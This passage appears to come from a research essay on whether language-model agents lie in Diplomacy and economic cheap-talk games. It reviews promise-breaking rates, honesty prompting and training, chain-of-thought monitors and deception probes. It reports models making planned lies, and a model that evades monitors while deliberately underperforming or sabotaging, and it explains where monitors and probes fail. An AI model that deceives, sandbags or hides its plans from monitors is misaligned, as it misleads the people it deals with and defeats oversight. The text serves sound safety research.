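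A developer could rebuild Cicero this way, with one strong language model to plan and another to write messages, and train the second without rewarding it for points. Some researchers prefer not to separate the two jobs. Guan and colleagues complain that Cicero's separately trained models make it inconvenient for an agent to keep improving. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that external strategy modules take away the language model's own strategic agency, and trains a single model without them. These may be good reasons to combine planning and writing if the goal is a better negotiator, but combining them removes the point at which a developer could compare the messages with the plans.

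### Asking and training for honesty

The easiest constraint to add is an instruction such as "never tell another player something you don't intend to do". Prompts can change how a model plays. When Duffy and colleagues rewrote their instructions to encourage attacks, the share of Mistral-Small's orders that told a unit to hold fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. An instruction to be honest might reduce lying just as much. But the model would also have its other instructions, which in their basic version tell it to achieve "world domination" and expand aggressively. If the instructions conflicted, nothing outside the model would determine which it followed.

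*Evolving Deception* (2026) tested the opposite instruction, explicit permission to deceive, on language models that bid against each other for work. The models deceived in most cases without any encouragement, and permission made them fabricate more. The density of deception in GPT-5's bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78, but permission didn't improve the agents' win rates. Instructions therefore affect how much these models deceive, but a ban wouldn't necessarily reduce deception by a similar amount, since models that deceive without permission may also deceive despite a ban.

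Fine-tuning is meant to make a model honest regardless of the prompt. *When Agents Collude* (2026) uses 10,000 examples in which a model either discloses its relevant goals and intentions or answers follow-up questions truthfully. The researchers first train small models on these examples. They then use the small models as fixed teachers for larger ones, which learn to answer more as the teacher would.

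Such examples address the right failing, but training on them adjusts only the words of the model's answers. A model could learn to sound candid about its intentions without changing how it later picks its orders. To teach it to match the two, a developer would need examples that contain both messages and orders, as Cicero's training data did. The developer could, for example, take the wrapped model's own games, label each message with the orders it conveys, and train the model to write that message when those orders are stored. This would strengthen the second premise, but the model could still store orders it doesn't intend to carry out.

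Honesty training also has to hold up through later training. The results in *Used Car Salesbots?* suggest that if a developer first trains a model to be candid and then trains it to win negotiations, the second stage could undo part of the first. The paper recommends honesty constraints from a third party, explicit training against deception, or more careful reward design before anyone deploys such negotiators.

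In their small games, Sahbane and colleagues trained the speaker as if it could not influence the listener. This method is a poor fit for Diplomacy because it would also remove the speaker's reason to offer England support or propose a truce.

A developer could also train a model to confess after each turn whether it had lied. This would work best for facts that a program can verify, such as whether France's orders broke a promise, but England can already see that for itself. To reward truthful confessions about intentions, the developer would have to know what the model intended when it wrote the message, and the original problem is that no record of this exists. The model might also make up an explanation on the spot. And because the confession comes after the orders, it can help to correct the model later but can't prevent the loss of Belgium.

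### Whether an honesty rule covers games

A developer who trains a model to be honest also has to decide which statements the rule covers. A rule against every false sentence would stop the model from writing fiction or playing a villain. The usual solution is to distinguish sincere statements, which the speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which the speaker and listener both understand don't express the speaker's own view. An actor who says "I have poisoned the king" isn't lying, and neither is a model that writes a one-sided essay because a user asked for one.

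Messages in Diplomacy don't clearly belong to either group. They look like role-play because the model speaks as France in a game that permits lying, and whoever set up the game may have told it to win. But a theatre audience knows that the line about poison is not a report, whereas England has to decide whether to move its fleet based on what France says. Because England may rely on it, "I'll support you into Holland" counts as a sincere statement, even though both players know that such statements are often false.

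The person who runs the game can ask the model to play a ruthless France, but that doesn't mean the player who receives its messages has consented. This matters little when all seven players are language models, but much more when one is a person who doesn't know a machine is playing, as in Cicero's league games.

A model that has learned to be honest except in role-play may treat everything in a game as role-play, which would leave the honesty rule with no effect there. It might also treat a simulated negotiation this way, or a real one that resembles a game. A developer who wants an honest player would have to state that the rule applies to promises made within the game. The model would then have to follow that instruction in the same situations where training to win encourages lying.

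## How often language models break their word in games

Language models often break their word in games, at measured rates from zero to nearly 99%. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10% to 99% depending on the game. But a high rate doesn't always mean that a model lied. Most researchers compare what a model said with what it did, and few also record what it planned before it spoke.

### Promises in full games of Diplomacy

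Duffy and colleagues measured how reliably four models from 2025 kept their promises in Diplomacy. Each model played France in eight games. In the standard set-up, copies of Devstral-Small, a small model, played the other six powers. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and another read France's next orders and judged whether it had kept them. When the first copy found several possible promises, the researchers used only the one it was most confident about.

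| Model | Non-aggression | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support | All promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% | about 44% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% | about 46% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% | 51.2% |

The table gives the share of promises that each model broke. Duffy and colleagues report overall rates only for the most and least reliable models. The rates for the other two are estimates based on how many promises of each type they made.

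Part of the gap between Kimi K2 and Gemini comes from what they promised. All four models usually broke their offers of a joint attack, which made up nearly half of Kimi's promises and a quarter of Gemini's. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises as Kimi, its overall rate would have been about 40%.

All four models broke most of their promises to attack together or lend support, but kept most of their promises to leave another player alone. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand the strategic disadvantages of their promises and break those that would most limit their freedom. A simpler explanation is that promises to leave someone alone are easier to keep. A player can keep a promise to stay out of Belgium by doing nothing, and with the basic prompts Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold more than half the time. To keep a promise of support, a model has to remember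 it and write a correct order for it.

Support orders are also the hardest for these models. The prompt lists each unit's legal moves and the ways a player can support its own units, but the model must work out how to support another player's units. Duffy and colleagues found that models seldom ordered support and often got it wrong. The judge's instructions count a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, even if the model meant to give it.

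A model might also break a promise by forgetting it. It chooses its orders without seeing the full negotiations, so a promise it leaves out of its private summary may not influence the orders.

Some of the broken promises may not have been promises. The first judge's instructions cover suggestions such as "Let's..." and conditional offers such as "If you..., then I...". If France offers to attack Germany on the condition that England joins in, and England declines, France breaks no promise by not attacking. But the second judge is instructed to decide based on the sender's later actions, so it could easily miss that the condition wasn't met.

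This method compares messages only with orders, as does the count of Cicero's broken commitments, so even a perfect judge couldn't tell a lie from a change of plan. The published rates don't use what the models wrote about their intentions in their private summaries.

The method can miss betrayals too. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, demanded in autumn 1906 that Italy withdraw two armies and offered a demilitarized zone in the Alps in return. Italy complied, and Kimi invaded in spring 1908. Duffy and colleagues present this as an example of treachery, but their second judge checks only the next set of orders, so it wouldn't have linked the invasion to the offer. In its private diary for the invasion, Kimi explained why the move to Rome was useful, but the entry doesn't show whether Kimi had planned it when it made the offer.

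The rates are therefore a rough measure of how far another player could rely on these models' promises, which was not very far. They can't be compared with Cicero's rate of under 1%, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises.

### Announcements the models didn't choose

Simpler games remove most of the room for incompetence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six games that economists have long used to study cooperation:

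- In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish.
- In the El Farol Bar game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go.
- In the Volunteer's Dilemma, everyone loses heavily unless at least one player volunteers.
- In the Tragedy of the Commons, players fish from a lake that collapses if they catch too much between them.
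- In the Public Goods game, players decide how much to pay into a pool that grows and is then shared equally.
- In the Weakest Link game, players choose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort determines everyone's reward.

The first three games offer two choices, and the other games offer the whole numbers from 0 to 5. The researchers gave each model the rules, its own public announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked for its actual choice. They supplied the announcements themselves and worked through every relevant combination, so all nine models faced the same choices.

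On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The average differed by about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five.

Calling every such departure a lie, as Shi and colleagues do, is a stretch, because the model never made the announcement and there was no other player to deceive. The percentage should also be compared with the rate for a model that ignores its announcement and picks the choice it rates best. In a game with two choices, the assigned announcement will match that pick half the time, so the "lying rate" will be 50%. With six choices, the two will match one time in six, and the rate will be 83.3%. Averaged over the six games, the rate for such a model would be 66.7%.

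GPT-5-mini scored 66.7%, exactly the baseline, with 50% in each two-choice game and 83% in each of the others. GPT-5 (63.9%) and Gemini 3 Flash were close to the baseline. The experiment mainly shows that telling these models they have announced something has little effect on what they do. Qwen3-30B was the clear exception. In the Public Goods game, it always contributed the amount it had announced, although contributing nothing would have earned it more.

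Some departures from an announced plan are harmless or even helpful. Suppose three players share a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The model has announced that it will catch two, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, they catch ten, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. If the model catches one instead, it earns 1 and saves the lake. Shi and colleagues classify departures by whether they help the player and the group, assuming that the others do what they announced.

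| Effect of the departure | How often models made it when they could |
|---|---|
| Player gains, group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| Player gains, group loses | 38.4% |
| Player doesn't gain, group gains | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

On average, the models took harmless gains about twice as often as harmful ones, but they differed widely. In the three-player versions of the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, where a player can gain only at the others' expense, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B took every chance to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took two-thirds of the chances in the Diner's Dilemma and half in the Public Goods game.

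Other departures from announced plans look like mistakes. In the three-player El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario, even though half of these switches would have left it worse off if the other players had done what they announced.

The models also gave brief reasons for their choices. In 20,428 cases where a model broke its announcement, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate how far the reasons acknowledged this. About half of the reasons didn't mention the announcement at all. The share was 83% for GPT-5-mini and 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers conclude that most promise-breaking is unreflective pursuit of a higher payoff rather than deliberate deception.

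This is plausible, but short explanations are weak evidence for it. The prompt asked for "brief reasoning", and a model may leave out something it considered. In one case, Qwen3-30B wrote that catching any fish would violate its promise and that catching none was best, but its recorded choice was to catch five. This counts as a broken promise in the experiment, although a slip in reporting the answer seems more likely.

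### Recording the plan first

The same team later let the models make their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five models play the six games for ten rounds, with three stages in each round:

1. Each model privately writes down what it plans to do, what it will announce, and how it will react to the others.
2. The models announce their choices one after another, and each sees the announcements made before its own.
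3. Each model sees all the announcements and makes its actual choice in private.

After each round, the models see what everyone did and rate how much they trust each of the others. These ratings go into the prompt for the next plan.

The private plan makes it possible to distinguish planned lies from promises that seemed sincere when the model made them, which the Diplomacy study couldn't do. A model tells a planned lie if it plans to order the expensive dish, announces the cheap one and then orders the expensive one. If it had planned to order the cheap dish, as it announced, then its promise seems sincere even though it broke it.

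The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, first in groups where every player was the same model. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of announcements that the model broke, followed by the percentage that it broke as planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97 / 97 | 27 / 26 | 98 / 98 |
| El Farol Bar | 49 / 16 | 37 / 27 | 99 / 99 |
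| Tragedy of the Commons | 74 / 40 | 54 / 48 | 10 / 3 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29 / 1 | 62 / 28 | 66 / 57 |
| Public Goods | 26 / 24 | 20 / 18 | 88 / 83 |
| Weakest Link | 15 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 19 |

Averaged over all the cells, the models broke 49% of their announcements, and 39% were planned lies. So about four in five broken announcements were lies according to the models' own plans, but this share varied widely. In the Diner's Dilemma, nearly all the broken announcements were planned lies, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma, fewer than one in twenty of GPT-5.2's were. Anyone who compared only its announcements with its actions in that game would have mistaken its changes of mind for lies.

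The rates also changed with experience. In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but fewer than one in ten in the last. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10% in the first round to about a third by the fourth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model learned to leave the volunteering to others.

There are several reasons to treat the planned share with caution. The first prompt has separate questions about what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests that the two might differ. The last prompt shows the model its private plan again and stresses that its "ACTUAL" choice is private, so a model that planned to deceive may do so partly because of the reminder. Shi and colleagues also note that the written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

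The order of the stages creates another problem. Four of the five players hear at least one announcement before making their own, so they may have good reason to change their plans. Suppose a model plans to go to the bar, hears two others say they are going, announces that it will stay at home, and stays at home. It has been honest, but the researchers classify it as intending to deceive because its announcement differs from its original plan. Claude's choices fell into this category 22% of the time in the El Farol game, and at least some of these were probably honest changes of plan. Recording a second private plan just before the announcement would distinguish those from intended deception.

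This objection applies less to the planned lies in the table, because in those cases the model also broke its announcement. Even so, Shi and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems.

### A dinner bill split five ways

The Diner's Dilemma shows why a rate of broken announcements can be misleading. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8. The cheap dish is worth 5 and costs 2. Five diners split the bill equally, so each one's payoff is

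value of own dish − (total bill ÷ 5).

| What the group orders | Payoff for each expensive order | Payoff for each cheap order |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | – | 3.0 |
| One expensive, four cheap | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Four expensive, one cheap | 3.2 | −1.8 |
| Five expensive | 2.0 | – |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more from the food and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only 1.2 of that, so the diner comes out 3.8 ahead whatever the others order. The game is a larger version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a diner who cares only about the payoff should order the expensive dish and ignore what the others say.

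When all the players were copies of the same model, GPT-5.2 almost always announced the cheap dish and always ordered the expensive one. Claude did the same in the first round, but after that it usually announced the expensive dish and ordered it. Both models averaged 2.00. Llama announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and averaged 2.99.

GPT gained nothing by lying, because the other copies ordered the expensive dish anyway. Claude gave up most of its lies without losing anything. Llama broke its word even more often than GPT, but this benefited the other copies. A single rate of broken announcements therefore makes Llama and GPT look similar, even though the Llama group cooperated and the GPT group didn't.

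The results changed when the researchers mixed the models. A single Llama that spoke first among four copies of GPT averaged 0.82, while the GPT players averaged 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, it averaged 0.02, and the Claude players averaged 2.62. The Llama did worse when it spoke last, after hearing the others. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models treat announcements. Llama seems to take them as commitments and cooperates when the others say they will, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding.

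Their other figures don't fit this explanation well. The four GPT players had a deception rate of 79%, but the four Claude players' rate was 14%. Claude almost always ordered the expensive dish, so it must usually have announced it truthfully. Llama therefore did worse among the more truthful players. Groups made up only of Llama players also ordered the cheap dish after every player had announced the expensive one.

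The payoffs suggest that Llama lost because it sometimes ordered the cheap dish when nobody else did. If the other four players always ordered the expensive dish, Llama's average payoffs imply that it ordered the cheap one about 30% of the time among GPT players and half the time among Claude players. GPT's false announcements may have misled it on some of those occasions, but that can't explain most of its losses to Claude.

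GPT's behavior also depended on the other players. It broke 97% of its announcements in groups of its own copies, but its deception rate was between 19% and 27% when most of the other players were Claude. It averaged almost exactly 2.00 in both kinds of group. Testing a model against itself may therefore reveal little about how often it would lie to other models, let alone to people.

### Does lying help a model win?

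None of these experiments compares a model that can lie with a copy that can't, so they give only indirect evidence on whether lying helps a model. Most of that evidence suggests that a model's actions mattered more than its words in these games.

Players sometimes made false announcements in rounds that ended badly for everyone. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, all the copies of Claude and Llama averaged −5, the worst possible result, which means that nobody volunteered in any of the 20 repetitions. But 60% of the Claude players and 98% of the Llama players broke their announcements in that round, so they must have said they would volunteer. If each player was counting on someone else's announcement, the lies helped produce that result.

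Honesty worked best where the players' interests coincided. In the Weakest Link game, each player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own effort. If all five players choose an effort of 5, each earns 5, and nobody can gain by announcing more effort than they choose. Claude kept every announcement in this game and earned the maximum of 5. GPT broke 15% of its announcements and averaged 0.62, while Llama broke 25% and averaged 2.44. GPT was more honest than Llama but earned less, so honesty alone doesn't explain the earnings.

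A model can also beat the others without deceiving them. In the El Farol game, a single Claude that spoke last among four copies of Llama averaged 8.55, while the Llama players earned almost nothing. Groups of Llama players nearly always stayed at home, so Claude could go to an almost empty bar. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps between models in this game as minimal, although this one was large.

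In Diplomacy, a lie has more time to help or hurt the player who tells it. Duffy and colleagues scored models by how long they survived and how many supply centres they held, with a bonus for winning early. Kimi K2, which broke the most promises, scored 40.6 (margin of error 3.7), and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which broke the fewest, scored 39.5 (margin of error 2.7). Mistral-Small broke promises more often than Gemini but scored only 31.1. Four models are too few to rule out an advantage from breaking promises, but these scores show no sign of one.

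Duffy and colleagues also compared Kimi with o3, an OpenAI model that kept good relations with other players even as it grew powerful. Without messages, o3 beat Kimi by 3.1 points. With messages, its lead shrank to 0.65, too small to distinguish from chance. They suggest that friendly relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a less loyal player would have an advantage. But they don't report how often o3 broke its promises, and the margins of error are around three points, so the change in its lead could also be due to chance.

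The researchers separately tested whether lies persuade. They set up a position in which the other six powers, all played by Mistral-Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies both worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, but lies succeeded only 11% of the time. A fake administrator's command telling the listener to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time.

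The test shows that a small model is easy to manipulate, but stronger models or people might respond differently. Success meant only that a power stopped describing Turkey as an enemy after one phase of talks. The test didn't measure whether Turkey gained territory or what happened once the other powers discovered the lie. Apologies also worked, so the test doesn't show that a player has to lie to be persuasive.

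### Models told to win, but not to be honest

In all three studies, the instructions encouraged the models to seek the best result for themselves. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie* both used the instruction "maximize your outcome", and the Diplomacy prompts included instructions to expand aggressively. The models were never told to keep their word, and the only penalty for breaking it was whatever the other players might do in response, so a model could reasonably have treated deception as part of the task.

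Neither these studies nor the experiments with permission to deceive in *Evolving Deception* can therefore show how much an instruction to be honest would help. *When Agents Lie* recommends testing explicit instructions about what announcements mean, as well as penalties for breaking them. Its three stages would suit a test in which half the groups received one extra sentence, "Announce only what you intend to do". If the instruction made the models more honest, their announcements would match their private plans more often. If the models only became more careful about what they wrote in their plans, the recorded lies would disappear but they would break their announcements just as often.

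## Reading a model's plan from its reasoning and activations

An end-to-end language model has no stored intent for its developer to compare with its messages. The developer can instead look for the plan in the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) or its activations (the numbers its network computes as it processes text). The developer can normally see both, but the other players can't. Either could replace Cicero's intent if it reliably showed, before a message was sent, what the model was going to do.

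### Comparing the reasoning with the message

Suppose a language model plays France and reasons before it writes to England. Its chain of thought reads: "Picardy can take Belgium with support from Burgundy, unless the English fleet supports the defence. I should tell England I'm staying out." The model then drafts the message "I have no designs on Belgium this turn". A second model, the monitor, reads both texts and blocks the draft.

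A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought could catch deception that Cicero's filter would miss, because reasoning can include purposes as well as orders. A line such as "Mention Norway so that the fleet leaves" is evidence that a true remark was meant to mislead, which a list of planned orders can't provide.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for this kind of monitoring to work. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning. People must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch the bad behaviour, and it must do better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone. In Diplomacy, the reasoning could add a lot, because messages and orders alone can't show what France intended.

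The first condition is harder to meet. A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so to solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. France may need to do this to plan an attack that involves Germany and has a fallback if Germany backs out. But denying the attack takes no more reasoning than admitting it, so France could lie without writing that it had decided to.

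The monitor could still catch the denial if France had written out its orders while planning the attack. But if France chooses its orders only after the talks, the reasoning behind the message may contain no plan.

### How faithful the reasoning is

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A common test adds a hint to a question and checks whether the hint changes the model's answer and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. For a model playing France, the hint could be a rumour that England's fleet is about to leave. If the model attacks only when it has heard the rumour, but its reasoning never mentions the fleet, the reasoning has left out the cause of the attack.

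In 2025, researchers measured how much the reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1, revealed during training, and concluded that training had not materially reduced this. But on some tasks, including difficult science questions with a hint that gave away the answer, the reasoning became shorter and less revealing. Like those questions, a denial in Diplomacy requires little reasoning.

Results from one test may also be a poor guide to results from another. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how a model receives a cue. A model that mentions hints in exam questions might therefore not mention what it learned from a German message halfway through a negotiation.

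Monitoring doesn't require completely faithful reasoning. France's reasoning could leave out most of what made Belgium attractive and still state the planned attack, which is enough for monitoring. It could also describe the military position accurately but leave out the decision to lie. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for testing faithfulness and monitorability separately.

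In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested whether a monitor can recognize a lie from a model's reasoning. They trained 13 models to behave in some hidden way and to deny it when asked. One model treated every user as a woman. When a user asked whether it thought they were male or female, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny knowing this, and then denied it in its answer.

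Another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and the answers and rated its confidence that each answer was a lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it identified as honest, was 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, which they acknowledge favoured the monitor. The result therefore applies only when the evidence is in the text, and it doesn't show how often a lying model would put it there.

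In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the attack if it had been running.

### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that the model's reasoning was less useful to a monitor than the reasoning of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The news site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% for controlling its reasoning, up from 16.1% for Sol.

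Astra's system card, which The Stack quotes, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths", which suggests that the drop isn't simply due to Astra writing less. The card also reports that Astra can now complete far more tasks without any chain of thought.

OpenAI tested Astra both in ordinary conditions and in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade its monitors, according to the card excerpts in *Astra is hard to monitor*. In the adversarial tests, Astra escaped detection when it deliberately did badly on evaluations, and sometimes when it carried out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Many lies in Diplomacy need little reasoning, so this limit would not help much there.

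A model that can hide its plans when told to won't necessarily hide them otherwise. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol and reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less.

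Press reports attribute the change partly to Astra's architecture. They describe it as a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more reasoning without text. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that some safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

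Google DeepMind also says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. A developer who relies on the chain of thought to keep a player honest would therefore need to repeat its tests on each new model.

### How a deception probe works

A probe looks for signs of deception in the activations, so it can work even when the chain of thought leaves the lie out. At each layer, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive examples, run a model on them, and save the activations. They then fit a formula such as

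score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w assigns a weight to each number in it, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that the score is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the probability that a random deceptive example scores higher than a random honest one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest examples above deceptive ones. To block messages, a developer also has to choose a score threshold, which determines the recall (the share of lies the probe catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of honest messages it flags).

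*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested probes in a text version of a hidden-role game. Five crewmates try to complete tasks while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. When someone finds a body, the players discuss who the killer might be and vote on whom to expel. The prompts gave the language models the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

The researchers trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Microsoft's Phi-4, which represents each token with 5,120 numbers. They trained one probe on paired honest and dishonest responses, none of them from Among Us. It still detected lying in the game with an AUROC of 0.94 and deception with an AUROC of 0.99, measured against GPT-4o-mini's labels.

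The probe may not be detecting lies, though its scores are impressive for a new setting. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that the deception label was closely correlated with being an impostor, and that crewmates almost never lied. A probe that detected only a player's role would therefore also have scored well. They acknowledge that their methods might work for such "uninteresting reasons".

### Lying, talking about lies, or playing a role

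The same experiments provide some evidence that lying and talking about lies look different inside a model. The researchers also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many components and gives each a description. A feature for acts of deception identified impostors with an AUROC of 0.851. One for contexts that involve deception or questions about truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.182, so it was usually stronger in crewmates, perhaps because they spend the meetings discussing who is lying. In Diplomacy, a detector based on the second feature might flag England for asking whether France was telling the truth.

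Lying is harder to separate from playing a dishonest role. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) used examples that instructed a model to lie, but the model may have answered correctly in 29–41% of them. The probes gave almost identical results whether or not the model had lied, with AUROCs between 0.998 and 1.000. They were detecting the instruction to be deceptive or its effect on the model. If the prompt tells France to play ruthlessly, a probe like this could flag everything it writes, including sincere offers of support.

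*Rift* (2026) shows another way to get a misleadingly good score. A probe trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, perfectly identified lies about science or history. But every lie in the data came from a prompt that began with a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question, so the probe might have learned only to recognize the game.

The strongest evidence that probes can detect the model's own belief comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They compared false denials of a hidden goal with true denials of goals the model didn't have. With the reasoning removed, the text alone couldn't show which denials were false. Their probes achieved AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last.

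A probe could do well on this test by recognizing the topic of the model's hidden training. Results from one of the eight models help rule this out. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free customers. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of its denials to free customers, even though the topic was the same.

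Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona for free customers might not "believe" that it has the goal. In Diplomacy, the probe's result could therefore depend on the role the model has adopted. If the model plays France as a character who sincerely wants peace, the probe might detect no lie in a promise that the model breaks when it later writes its orders.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". Its median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for one of their most powerful probes, so the activations added little in this test.

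### Do probes work in new settings?

A developer can't collect examples of every lie a Diplomacy player might tell, so a probe has to work on lies unlike the ones in its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on five basic types of truth worked well on each other's data but failed to detect sycophantic lies. A probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on the basic types, well below chance. Training on all the kinds of data together worked well on each of them.

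Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that their probes relied heavily on what appeared to be surface features of the training data. They used a language model to pick out the components of the activations that seemed to reflect deception more generally. In a test about insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data, but in a test about deliberate underperformance, it closed only 25%.

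*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Using the best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032 on average, while choosing the best probe for each kind in hindsight raised it by 0.108. This suggests training separate probes for false promises, false reports about third parties and false accounts of past moves.

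Cooney and colleagues tested three methods that don't read the chain of thought, first on models prompted to lie and then on the models they had trained to lie. The table gives the median results.

| Method | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe, applied to the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
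| New probe, applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Probabilities of yes and no for unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

All three did much worse on the trained lies. The earlier probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy was almost at chance because its threshold, which came from ordinary text, no longer separated the two. A developer who wants to block messages during a game has the same problem, because they have to set the threshold before anyone knows which messages are lies.

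Thresholds can also distort published results. The original study of the earlier probe reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues replicated it, they found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the method called for each response's average score. After they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results by using much more data and more complex probes. Their dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which include a statement the model should know is false. They tested the probes on agents that were secretly carrying out a second task alongside the user's. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

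The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's hidden steps than the monitor did. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also did well on most of the models from Cooney and colleagues, which suggests that the earlier failures were partly due to simpler probes and less varied data. But the comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly report AUROCs for these models, which don't depend on a threshold, and in the tests with agents they set the thresholds using the test data. They also warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use.

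### What a detector would do in one game

Suppose France sends 130 messages in a game, about as many as Cicero sent in a league game, and five of them are lies. Suppose also that a detector blocks 80% of lies and 2% of honest messages. On average, it would block four of the five lies and 2.5 of the 125 honest messages.

| Invented detector | Lies caught | Lies missed | Honest messages blocked | Share of blocked messages that are lies |
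|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 2% false alarms | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 62% |
| 80% recall, 10% false alarms | 4 | 1 | 12.5 | 24% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, three out of four blocked messages are honest. France might lose an ally because its offers of support don't arrive in time. Cicero used a filter that would have blocked even more of these honest messages, about 30, at the rates measured in its test.

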